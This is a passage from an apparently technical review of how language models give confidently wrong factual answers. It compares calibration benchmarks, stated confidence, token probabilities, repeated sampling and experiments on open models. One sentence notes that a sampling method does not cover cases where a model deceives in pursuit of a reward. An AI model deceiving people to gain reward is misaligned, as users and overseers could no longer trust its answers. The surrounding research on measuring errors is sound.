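The tests also treat hedges differently. AA-Omniscience's instructions are to give the answer with no explanation, which discourages a model from adding "probably". If a model says it is not aware of the answer but offers two possible names, the question counts as not attempted. In SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, a hedged answer that contradicts the key counts as wrong, so some of the errors in its results don't sound confident. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a reply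 that names the right footballer as a goalscorer and adds a wrong one with "I am not totally sure".

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong. That leaves 24% right for o4-mini and 22% for gpt-5-thinking-mini, so the two were about equally accurate, but o4-mini made nearly three times as many errors.

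If o4-mini had abstained on a random 52% of questions, its correct answers would have dropped from 24% to about 12%. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained that often and still answered 22% correctly, so its abstentions seem to fall mostly on questions it would have got wrong. The newer model may also have more factual knowledge, but the comparison suggests that it had some usable information about which of its answers were doubtful. The counts don't show whether o4-mini had the same information and answered anyway. Its wrong answers, 75% of the total, could be largely low-probability guesses.

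Models from different companies have long differed in how readily they abstain. In Wei and colleagues' original results, GPT-4o answered 99% of the questions, and its wrong answers made up 60.8% of all questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 35.0% and got 36.1% wrong. GPT-4o got more questions right, 38.2% compared with 28.9%, but Claude was right more often when it answered.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. It also reports that Opus 5 is more accurate overall than the earlier Opus 4.8 but produces slightly more factual hallucinations.

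### What models state when asked

To measure stated confidence, Wei and colleagues asked OpenAI models for a best guess and the percentage chance that it was correct. Answers given with higher percentages were more often right, but accuracy was well below stated confidence for all the models. Larger models were better calibrated than their smaller versions, with GPT-4o ahead of GPT-4o-mini and the reasoning model o1-preview ahead of o1-mini.

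For the consistency measure, they also asked the models each question 100 times, with some randomness, and compared the frequency of the most common answer with how often that answer was right. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model, and for o1-preview the two were roughly equal. So o1-preview was close to calibrated when its confidence was measured by repetition, even though the percentages it stated for the same questions were overconfident.

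The agreement may be partly an artifact of the method. Wei and colleagues counted two answers as the same only if their text matched. Grouping answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, would tend to raise the frequencies, and o1-preview might then look overconfident on this measure too.

The largest published gaps between stated confidence and accuracy come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions across mathematics, the sciences and the humanities. Many of them require reasoning as well as recall. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked four OpenAI models to state their confidence in each answer. Their calibration error is similar to ECE, but it squares the gap in each bin before averaging and then takes the square root, which gives more weight to large gaps. As a baseline, they replaced each model's stated confidence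 with random numbers from 0 to 100.

| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 96% | 80% | 42% |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |

Three of the models would have been better calibrated if they had stated random confidence percentages. The improvement in o3's calibration is less impressive than it looks, because o3 spread its stated confidence almost evenly over the whole range and was no more accurate when its confidence was high than when it was low. On a test where nearly every answer is wrong, a model can reduce its calibration error just by stating lower confidence.

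Han and colleagues then tested o3 on GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems. It got 96.7% right but stated an average confidence of 84%, with a calibration error of 24%. When they also asked it to explain its confidence, the calibration error fell to 9% and accuracy hardly changed, although o3 never gave the explanation. So stated confidence depends on the wording of the request, as token probability does.

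These figures are from April 2025 and are now out of date. By September 2026, Artificial Analysis had measured 59.1% accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam for Fable 5.1. If a model with that accuracy stated 93% confidence on every answer, the gap between its confidence and accuracy would be 34 points, compared with 85 for o1, even if it were no better at judging its own answers.

### Hard and easy questions

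In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 open and closed models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, on six sets of questions. Average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%, but the gap varied widely between question sets. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, where they got 58.6% right, and when judging whether a supplied answer was true or invented. Nearly all were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

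Psychologists call this pattern in people the hard-easy effect. It arises whenever confidence varies less than accuracy does, and it doesn't require a special tendency to overstate confidence on hard questions. A model that stated 80% confidence in every answer would be 20 points overconfident on a test where it got 60% right and 15 points underconfident on one where it got 95% right.

Michael and colleagues devised LifeEval to vary difficulty while keeping the task the same. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and estimates the chance that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. The real chance comes from official US life tables. The models' estimates averaged 34.2% for the 1-year range, where the real chance was 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, where it was 92.0%.

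The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did much better on LifeEval than the six chat models. Their average ECE was 0.037, compared with 0.150, and their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance, compared with 0.48. Claude Haiku 3, a small chat model, stated 79.8% on average when its real chance was 53.0%. But a model can work out the probabilities in LifeEval from general knowledge of lifespans. It has much less to calculate from when recalling who won an award in 2010, so the good results may not carry over to factual recall.

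The way Michael and colleagues cleaned their data could also affect the averages. They dropped 54 responses in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", and kept only questions that every model had answered in a usable form. This reduced the law school set from 230 questions to 86.

### Comparison with human quiz players

People are overconfident too, which raises the question of whether models are worse. In *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), human teams competed against models in a quiz where a moderator reads out increasingly easy clues. A team can interrupt to answer, but a wrong answer loses points, so doing well requires both knowing the answer and judging when one knows it. The tournament had 17 human teams, 243 questions and three models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 and the small open model Mistral-7b-Instruct. The models interrupted when the token probability of their current guess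 passed a threshold, so the matches did not test stated confidence.

The models, especially GPT-4, interrupted too early and with wrong answers more often than people did. The best quarter of human teams had a peak rate of correct interruptions more than twice that of the best model, partly because people were better at acting on what they knew. For most of each question, the top models' guesses were more accurate than those of three quarters of the players in a separate survey of 15 people. But on most questions, the players were more than 50% likely to interrupt when their guess was right, while the models stayed below 45%.

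Sung and colleagues also collected the models' stated confidence. Expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.224 for GPT-4o and 0.259 for GPT-4, compared with 0.693 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.784 for Mistral. The weaker models were wrong most of the time and rarely lowered their stated confidence to match.

Some of the human advantage comes from the study's design. The question writers saw GPT-3.5's guesses as they worked, and their instructions encouraged clues that drew confident wrong guesses from it. The thresholds for interrupting came from ordinary quiz questions, and a threshold that works on those will be too low for questions written to mislead a model. The human players were also experienced competitors, and the models are now old.

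### Where the errors concentrate

In the quiz, models did best when clues contained distinctive names, even for obscure subjects. For example, the name of one protein was enough for them to identify telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes. They did badly when clues described something without naming it, such as a piece of music by Ravel, and when several answers were plausible. One question about the novelist Alice Walker mentioned her trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston. GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", the name most strongly associated with the town, while human players answered correctly. Literature was the weakest or second-weakest category for every model but the strongest for people. All the models did relatively well on science.

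AA-Omniscience shows differences between models more clearly than differences between subjects. In 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and in science, engineering and mathematics. Grok 4 Fast ranked 16th overall but 7th in science, engineering and mathematics. The published comparison rescales scores within each domain, so it can't show whether law questions produce more errors than medical questions.

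Jackson and colleagues found that larger open models, whose parameter counts are public, answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) notes that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a higher net score than the larger Kimi K2 models because its hallucination rate was only 51%.

Longer answers leave more room for error than the one-line replies in these tests. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes HalluHard, which asks models about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming in three-turn conversations. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases and GPT-5.2 Thinking in 53.8%. With search, the rate for Opus 4.5 was still about 30%. When Opus 4.5 answered research questions without search, 38.6% of its references failed a check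 that the source existed, but 83.9% failed a check that the source supported the claim. Checking only that a cited paper exists would therefore miss many of the errors.

### Question selection and answer keys

These percentages don't estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use, because the test makers chose questions that are hard for models. For SimpleQA, question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions for AA-Omniscience, and Artificial Analysis tested them on models from many companies to make sure they were hard enough.

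This kind of selection lowers accuracy and can make a calibrated model look badly overconfident. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model is 90% confident in each of its answers to 1,000 questions, gets 900 right, and always gives the same answer when asked again. If a test maker keeps only the 100 questions it got wrong, the model will still be 90% confident on those questions but always wrong. SimpleQA's rule is looser, but it skews GPT-4o's results in the same direction, because GPT-4o is closely related to the models used for screening.

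Wei and colleagues cite the low scores of Claude models as evidence that the questions are hard for models in general. This is a fair check on difficulty, but it doesn't settle whether the questions measure calibration fairly, because models trained on much the same text may share some of their confident mistakes. The overconfidence in SimpleQA's curves is probably real, since other tests also find it on hard questions, but its size is specific to this set of questions.

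Comparisons between models on the same test are safer but can still be biased. Jackson and colleagues warn that GPT-5's wording might favour models from its own family. Training on published questions seems a smaller worry for AA-Omniscience, because Artificial Analysis released only a tenth of the original questions, and across 86 models the average difference between net scores on public and private questions was 0.2 points.

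Answer keys also contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues had another person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined the 56 answers that the automatic grader marked as wrong. In 28 cases the question or the key was at fault, for example because reputable websites gave different dates for the same event. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) therefore estimates an error rate of about 3% for the whole set.

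A 3% error rate in the answer key can greatly distort the count of confident errors for a strong model, though it hardly matters for GPT-4o, which got 60.8% wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly, each with 99% confidence. If 30 of the keys are wrong, the model will be scored as making 30 confident errors, three times the 10 that a calibrated model would make. The same rate of faulty keys in AA-Omniscience could account for more than half of the roughly 5% of questions that Gemini 4 Carbon appears to get wrong.

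Strict grading can also count an incomplete answer as an error. AA-Omniscience's instructions to the grader include a question about which version of NumPy, a programming library, introduced a certain feature. The expected answer is "1.5.0", and the grader must mark "1.5" as incorrect, even though the instructions describe that answer as correct but incomplete. Anyone collecting confident errors from such a test needs to check each one by hand before treating it as a false belief.

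## Token probabilities and repeated sampling in closed models

A closed model's token probabilities might show uncertainty that its stated confidence doesn't reflect. Outsiders can see these probabilities only if the developer's service returns them, and otherwise have to estimate them by sampling the model repeatedly.

### Access to log-probabilities

Most published measurements come from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, which answer without reasoning at length first. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) obtained the 20 most probable tokens at each step from four of these models. OpenAI's reasoning models have been harder to study. Michael and colleagues could not get log-probabilities from o3, and Tao and colleagues report no token-probability scores for the OpenAI reasoning models or the three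 Claude models they tested.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) uses log-probabilities from Gemini 3 Flash, a closed reasoning model. Kumaran works at Google DeepMind and used the model through an internal Google service, so outsiders may not have had the same access.

| Closed models | What the researchers obtained | Study |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini | 20 most probable tokens | Villani and colleagues |
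| GPT-4o | 5 most probable tokens | Michael and colleagues |
| o3 | Nothing | Michael and colleagues |
| Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, 3.7 Sonnet | No scores reported | Tao and colleagues |
| Gemini 1.5 and 2.0, Grok 2 and 3 | Probabilities of the model's own tokens | Tao and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Probabilities of the answer options, through an internal service | Kumaran |

Access to token probabilities depends on the service as well as the model. Kumaran had no suitable log-probabilities for Kimi K2 Think or GPT-oss-120B, although both are open models. These studies all predate the newest closed models of December 2026, and companies change what their services return, so the table shows only past access.

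### GPT-4 before and after later training

The GPT-4 plots that Kalai and colleagues reprint come from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* of March 2023. They compare the model's confidence, measured as the probability it gave to its chosen answer, with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. The expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.007 for the base model and 0.074 after reinforcement learning.

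Outsiders could not repeat the comparison because OpenAI made only the tuned version generally available. Tao and colleagues found the opposite result in the open Qwen3 models, whose tuned versions had a lower ECE than the base versions and were better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

### Probabilities of exactly 1

Later GPT-4 models often returned a probability of exactly 1 for their top answer to multiple-choice questions. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling*, put 1,531 MMLU questions to several models and recorded the probability of the most probable option. It was exactly 1 on 45.7% of the questions for GPT-4o mini and 22.7% for GPT-4o, compared with 0.1% for the open model Llama 3.1 405B.

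These figures amount to about 700 questions for GPT-4o mini and 350 for GPT-4o. Any wrong answer among them would count as a confident error at any threshold. Overall accuracy (74.9% for GPT-4o mini and 83.6% for GPT-4o) gives little indication of how many such errors occurred. GPT-4o mini made about 384 errors in total, and anywhere from none to all of them could have been among the 700.

A language model cannot give a token a probability of exactly 1, because the formula for the probabilities gives every token in the vocabulary more than zero. A reported 1 is the result of rounding. Zellinger and Thomson suggest that the cause may be quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. A reported probability of 1 is also a poor sign of knowledge, since GPT-4o mini was less accurate than GPT-4o but returned a 1 twice as often.

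Rounding matters because much of the useful information is in small differences near 1. An answer with a probability of 0.98 leaves twice as much probability for other answers as one with 0.99. To enlarge these differences, Zellinger and Thomson replaced each probability p with log(1/(1 − p)), which turns 0.98 into 3.9, 0.99 into 4.6 and 0.999 into 6.9. They then used 285 questions with known answers to learn how the transformed values related to accuracy. On new questions, GPT-4o mini's ECE was 0.047 with the transformation and 0.148 without it. For GPT-4o, the figures were 0.048 and 0.112.

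An outsider with a few hundred graded questions can therefore correct much of the overconfidence. But the correction assigns the same confidence to every answer with a reported token probability of exactly 1. If 90% of those answers are right, the best corrected confidence for all of them is 0.9, and the token probability can't be used to identify the 10% that are wrong.

### Why written-out reasoning pushes the probability towards 1

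Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which changes what the probability of the final answer measures. Suppose someone asks a model for the year of an event 100 times, and the reasoning ends with "so the year was 1912" in 60 runs and "so the year was 1915" in the other 40. People nearly always repeat a conclusion they have just stated, so repeating the year is by far the most predictable continuation. The model might therefore give 1912 a probability of 0.999 in the 60 runs and 1915 a probability of 0.999 in the other 40.

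At least 40 of the 100 answers are wrong, yet each has a token probability of 0.999. The doubt was present earlier, when the reasoning could have gone either way. In symbols,

P(answer | question) = Σ P(reasoning | question) × P(answer | question, reasoning)

where the sum runs over all the reasoning texts the model could write. The overall probability of 1912 is about 0.6. The service returns only the last factor, for the one reasoning text that the model happened to produce. A value near 1 shows that the answer agrees with the reasoning, and the reasoning may be wrong.

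In their study of 11 models, Michael and colleagues planned to compare token probabilities with stated confidence for GPT-4o and two Llama models, but their prompts asked for reasoning first. They published the comparison with a warning that a phrase such as "therefore the answer should be: C" biases the probability of the letter that follows. Token probabilities tended to be higher than stated confidence and were slightly worse calibrated in most cases. This doesn't show that stated confidence is generally the better guide, because the reasoning had largely determined the answer before they measured its probability.

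Kumaran tried to measure the probability before the model reached its conclusion by cutting the reasoning off after 95% of its length, asking for the current answer and reading the probabilities of the options. On hard questions from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam with up to ten options per question, Gemini 3 Flash's saturation was about 9% at the cut and 71% once the reasoning was complete. The earlier probabilities were no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was about 0.52, close to guessing, compared with 0.58 at the end. Gemini often had not yet settled on an option at the cut, so the probabilities there were a poor guide to the answer it eventually gave.

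### How the choice of score changes the result

Even without reasoning, an answer can be scored from its token probabilities in several ways. Suppose a reply has a 49-token explanation, in which every token has probability 0.95, followed by a one-letter answer. The table shows three ways to score the reply when the model is almost certain of the letter and when it gives it a probability of only 0.5.

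| Score | Letter at 0.999 | Letter at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the letter alone | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| Product over all 50 tokens | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean over all 50 tokens | 0.951 | 0.938 |

The geometric mean hardly registers the doubt, because 49 of the 50 tokens concern the wording of the explanation. Tao and colleagues used this score in their study of 80 models, and they applied it to the whole reply, including a short step-by-step explanation. Their questions came from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options. They compared the score with stated percentages and with hedging words in the same replies. The results for five closed models on the first two measures were:

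| Model | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, stated | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.1% | 0.240 | 0.286 | 0.676 | 0.740 |
| GPT-4o | 72.6% | 0.125 | 0.208 | 0.646 | 0.706 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.1% | 0.074 | 0.176 | 0.684 | 0.748 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.5% | 0.091 | 0.177 | 0.707 | 0.721 |
| Grok 3 | 77.4% | 0.164 | 0.081 | 0.703 | 0.790 |

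For all the GPT models and Gemini 2.0 Flash, token probability was better calibrated than stated confidence but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. A score that barely changes from reply to reply would produce this pattern if its usual value were close to the model's accuracy. GPT-4.1's low expected calibration error (ECE) is therefore weak evidence that its token probabilities distinguish wrong answers from right ones. Tao and colleagues also dropped 17% of replies on average because they could not extract an answer or a confidence from them.

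Kumaran got the opposite ranking after telling the models to write only their chosen option and using only that option's probability. GPT-4o and three open models answered MMLU-Pro questions and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA. The option's probability separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for stated percentages. Both studies tested GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro questions, so the difference in scoring probably explains much of the disagreement, although the prompts also differed.

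Truncated lists of token probabilities cause smaller errors. When an answer option was missing from GPT-4o's five most probable tokens, Michael and colleagues set its probability to 0, then divided each option's probability by the total for all options. Suppose A has 0.90, B has 0.04, three non-letter tokens share 0.05, and the remaining 0.01 is off the list. The calculation gives A a probability of 0.90/0.94, or 0.957. If the missing options held all of the unlisted 0.01, the correct figure would be 0.90/0.95, or 0.947. Setting the missing options to 0 therefore raises A's probability by only one percentage point in this example, while leaving out the non-letter tokens raises it by about five.

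Truncation distorts entropy much more, because many improbable tokens can together contribute a lot to it. If one token has probability 0.6, four have 0.05 each and another 200 share the remaining 0.2 equally, the entropy is 2.29. The five most probable tokens contribute only 0.91 of this, and the top 20 contribute 1.01. A truncated list can therefore make a very uncertain prediction look fairly certain. Truncation makes little difference for a confident error, because the list already contains nearly all of the probability.

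### Stated confidence and the decision to answer

Kumaran also tested whether stated confidence is an estimate of correctness. A model answered a question and, in a separate request, rated its confidence. In a third request, the model was shown its answer and decided whether to give it to a user or abstain. If stated confidence is only an estimate of correctness, it should not predict this decision much better than it predicts whether the answer is right.

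Over 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, the rating predicted the decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC that was 0.16 higher on average. For the token probabilities of the four models that did not reason first, the average difference was 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero.

This difference could arise even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withheld every answer whose stated confidence fell below some level, stated confidence would predict the decision perfectly. To check this, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that the token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it predicted correctness no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.49. High stated confidence in a false answer may therefore partly reflect a tendency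 to give the answer rather than withhold it, separate from the evidence for it.

The argument relies on token probability capturing nearly all the information about correctness that stated confidence contains. That is plausible for models that answer immediately but not for reasoning models, whose final probabilities are often saturated. In four of the seven tests where Kumaran had both measures for a reasoning model, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better than token probability did. However, Kumaran found a similar pattern inside the open model Gemma 4. A probe on the hidden state just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, before the model had seen any request to decide, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66.

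In an earlier study of reasoning puzzles, *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, Pawitan and Holmes (2024) also found only a partial link between the two measures. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo to judge 250 logical arguments. Both models stated 100% confidence in every answer, though their accuracy was no higher than 70%, so the ratings couldn't help identify the wrong answers.

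### Repeated sampling as a substitute

Repeated sampling needs no log-probabilities. It also addresses the problem with written-out reasoning, because each sample includes a new line of reasoning. In the example of the two years, ten samples would typically contain about six answers of 1912 and four of 1915, even though each has a token probability of 0.999.

Farquhar and colleagues used this approach on GPT-4 in 2024, with the version of semantic entropy that needs only counts of answers. GPT-4 wrote short biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers split the biographies into 150 factual claims and labelled each one true or false by hand. For each claim, a model wrote several questions that the claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question several times without seeing the biography. The researchers grouped the new answers and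 the original claim by meaning, computed the entropy for each question and averaged the results. This score detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true.

Repeated sampling still misses errors that a model makes consistently, such as learned misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues place these outside their method's scope, along with systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model deceives in pursuit of a reward.

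A small number of samples can't measure very high confidence precisely. If a model's probability of giving a certain answer is 0.9, ten samples will all give that answer about 35% of the time. At the usual 95% level, ten identical answers rule out only probabilities below 0.74, and 100 identical answers rule out those below 0.97. Counting errors above a confidence threshold of 0.99 by sampling alone requires about 300 identical answers to each question.

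The result also depends on the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. Suppose a model gives one single-token answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3 at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 squares these probabilities and rescales them, so the first answer appears 84% of the time instead of 70%, even though the model's knowledge hasn't changed. Users of o3 could not adjust the temperature, because OpenAI fixed it at 1. A temperature of 0 should always select the most probable token, but when Pawitan and Holmes reran their questions at this setting, they got different answers to about 1% of them.

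They also tried asking the model to think again, which takes less computation. Answers that a model kept were more often right than answers it changed. However, GPT-4 Turbo changed so many right answers that its accuracy fell, and how often answers changed depended on the wording of the request. A changed answer can therefore reflect pressure from the request as well as doubt about the fact.

### Evidence on free recall

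Much of the token-probability evidence above comes from multiple-choice questions, which are a different task from recalling a fact. The options include the right answer, and a random guess among four is right a quarter of the time. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of SimpleQA questions correctly in free form, while the four models in Kumaran's four-option version got between 54% and 65%. The probability is also easier to interpret in multiple choice because there are only a few possible answers, each with its own letter. In free recall, a model can divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

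Tao and colleagues found that hedging words, stated percentages and token probabilities were all worse at separating right answers from wrong ones in law, philosophy, history and psychology than in mathematics, biology, health and physics. The first four subjects rely more on recalled knowledge, so average results for a whole exam probably overstate how well these measures work for factual recall.

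Zellinger and Thomson used free-form trivia questions from TriviaQA. To measure confidence, they asked the model in a second request whether its proposed answer was true, and took the probability of "Y" as the score. GPT-4o mini was completely certain, one way or the other, on 76.2% of these checks, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o. These figures measure the model's confidence in its verdict on the answer, which could be quite different from the probability of the answer itself.

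Villani and colleagues come closest to measuring free recall directly. They asked GPT-4o mini 500 questions from TriviaQA and 500 from NQ-Open, which contains questions people had typed into Google, and used GPT-4.1 nano to grade the answers. They compared three scores: the average token probability, a new score that combines the average and the highest token entropy in the answer, and the count-based version of semantic entropy from ten samples.

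| AUROC for GPT-4o mini | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.622 | 0.696 |
| Average and highest entropy combined | 0.636 | 0.700 |
| Semantic entropy from counts | 0.580 | 0.672 |

On TriviaQA, average token probability ranked a right answer above a wrong one in only about 62 of every 100 pairs. Semantic entropy did worse, even though it needed ten extra answers per question. Each figure is uncertain by three to five pairs per 100, and the differences between methods are small by comparison, so the TriviaQA results don't establish which method is best. The combined score's small advantage is also uncertain because Villani and colleagues built and tested it on the same 500 questions.

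These results show that token probabilities contain some information about factual errors in at least one closed model. They do not give the number of errors with a probability above a threshold such as 0.9, because an AUROC summarises the ranking of all the answers. A better way of combining the probabilities cannot detect the hardest cases, in which a model gives a false answer with high probability. Villani and colleagues acknowledge that the token entropies of such an answer look the same as those of a true one.

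## Experiments on when open models make confident errors

A closed model's token probabilities can show that a false answer was highly probable, but not why. Researchers can investigate the cause through controlled experiments on open models. They can establish what a model normally answers, change the prompt or switch to another version of the model, and read the full probabilities each time.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

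The hydrochloric acid example comes from such an experiment. Simhi and colleagues call errors of this kind CHOKE, short for "certain hallucinations overriding known evidence". An answer counts as one if it passes three checks:

- The model answers the plain question correctly in all six attempts.
- It answers wrongly when the prompt changes.
- Its confidence in the wrong answer exceeds a threshold.

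The experiments used two variations of the prompt. One had a preamble in the voice of a child. The other, which contained deliberate spelling mistakes, described two students, Alice and Bob, facing a hard general-knowledge test. Bob, the weaker student, gives the answers and needs to get only half of them right. Language models continue text plausibly, so a model might answer wrongly here simply because Bob would.

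*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, added 56 everyday prompts. Some were requests for help modelled on real chatbot conversations, and others instructions to keep to verifiable facts. The table gives the share of known facts that three base models got wrong under ten of these prompts and under the Alice and Bob story. The questions come from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches.

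| Model | TriviaQA, everyday | TriviaQA, Alice and Bob | Natural Questions, everyday | Natural Questions, Alice and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.7% | 4.2% | 7.1% | 9.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2% | 6.2% | 10.6% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.9% | 6.4% | 9.2% | 12.3% |

The everyday prompts caused roughly three quarters to nine tenths as many errors as the story about Bob, so role-play explains little of the effect. Telling a model to be accurate did not prevent the errors. Llama-3.1-8B normally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal but switched to the Arctic fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate".

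A model can give all six right answers in the knowledge test without being sure of the fact. The researchers sampled five of the six answers at a temperature of 0.5. At that temperature, a right answer with a probability of 0.7 and a single rival at 0.3 appears 84% of the time, so the model has a 43% chance of passing the whole test on that question. The knowledge test also included three example questions with answers, while the altered prompts had only one, and none of the altered settings was a plain prompt with one example. Some of the errors may therefore involve facts that the model only partly knew, where any change to the prompt could have changed the answer. This explanation is less likely when the model is highly confident in the wrong answer.

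An experiment by Simhi and colleagues gives some support to the distinction between known and unknown facts. They averaged a model's hidden states separately for right and wrong answers, then added the difference to its hidden states as it answered. This technique, called steering, supplies no new facts, so it should help mainly where the model already has the right answer. On TriviaQA, it corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on known facts and 5% to 7% of the errors on unknown ones. This gap was consistent across models and prompts, but steering left most errors uncorrected even on known facts.

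### Where the confidence threshold lies

The third check uses the token probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the two most probable tokens, or semantic entropy. Instead of fixing a level such as 0.9, the researchers chose the threshold t that minimises

(wrong answers with confidence above t) + (right answers with confidence below t)

In an example with ten wrong answers and ten right ones, two of the wrong answers and eight of the right ones have confidence above 0.8. Two more wrong answers and one more right one fall between 0.5 and 0.8, and the rest are below 0.5. A threshold of 0.5 puts four wrong answers above it and one right answer below it, for a total of five. A threshold of 0.8 puts two wrong answers above it and two right answers below it, for a total of four. The rule therefore selects 0.8, and two of the ten errors count as confident.

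The ratio of right answers to errors affects which threshold the rule selects. With 30 right answers spread in the same proportions, the totals become 4 + 3 = 7 at 0.5 and 2 + 6 = 8 at 0.8, so the rule now selects 0.5 and four errors count as confident. Right answers greatly outnumber errors on known facts, so Simhi and colleagues used equal numbers of each to keep the threshold strict.

With this rule, between 9% and 43% of the errors on known facts under everyday prompts were confident, depending on the model, question set and measure. When confidence was measured by token probability, base Mistral's shares were 17.6% on TriviaQA and 39.6% on Natural Questions. Multiplying these shares by the error rates in the table above gives roughly 1 confident error per 100 known facts on TriviaQA and 4 per 100 on Natural Questions.

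Mistral also shows what instruction tuning does to these figures.

| Measure | Question set | Base Mistral | Instruction-tuned Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | TriviaQA | 17.6% | 22.4% |
| Token probability | Natural Questions | 39.6% | 28.7% |
| Gap between top two tokens | TriviaQA | 18.1% | 21.8% |
| Gap between top two tokens | Natural Questions | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 11.2% | 22.8% |
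| Semantic entropy | Natural Questions | 20.0% | 31.2% |

About 20% of base Mistral's errors had a token probability of at least 0.5. After tuning, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. A filter that passes every answer above 0.9 would let through many more of the tuned model's errors. Yet on Natural Questions, under both measures based on token probability, a smaller share of errors exceeded the rule's threshold after tuning. The rule sets that threshold separately for each model, and tuning presumably made right answers more probable too. Tuning clearly made Mistral more confident in its errors, but these figures don't establish that it made the errors harder to tell from right answers.

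Base Mistral's threshold appears to have been near 0.5 or lower. If so, the model assigned some of its "certain" errors a probability of 0.5 or less, and these would not count as confident errors at the 0.9 level many filters use.

Model size made less difference than tuning. Gemma-2-27B made errors with about the same confidence as Gemma-2-9B, or slightly more. Tripling the size did not remove the problem, though two models from one family are too few to establish a trend.

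### Whether confident errors are a separate kind

Some errors will have high confidence by chance, and these should fall on different questions each time the prompt changes. To test this, Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under pairs of everyday prompt types. They measured the overlap with Jaccard similarity, which is the number of questions with confident errors under both prompts divided by the number with confident errors under at least one. If two prompts each produce 20 confident errors and share 8, the similarity is 8/32, or 25%.

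For base Llama on Natural Questions, with confidence measured by token probability, the similarity was 25.7%, compared with 5.1% for random selections of the same size from the model's errors. For base Mistral, the figures were 40.6% and 13.6%, and every other model tested also showed a clear difference.

The confident errors are therefore not just noise, but the test doesn't show that they have a different cause from other errors. If some questions consistently get more confident answers than others, for instance because a famous name is the obvious guess, the most confident errors will recur under any prompt. The same would happen if confidence varied smoothly from question to question, with no natural boundary between high-confidence and low-confidence errors.

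Whatever the cause of confident errors, methods that abstain when confidence is low worked much worse on them than on errors in general, where they worked well. Probes held up better on the confident errors. The drop for abstention methods is expected, given how the researchers selected those errors.

### Errors the model has no right answer for

Both studies leave out questions that a model cannot answer under the plain prompt. Llama-3.1-8B failed all six attempts on 31% of the TriviaQA questions and 64% of those from Natural Questions. Those failures could include learned misconceptions as well as confident inventions. The range of 9% to 43% excludes them, so it is not a share of all hallucinations.

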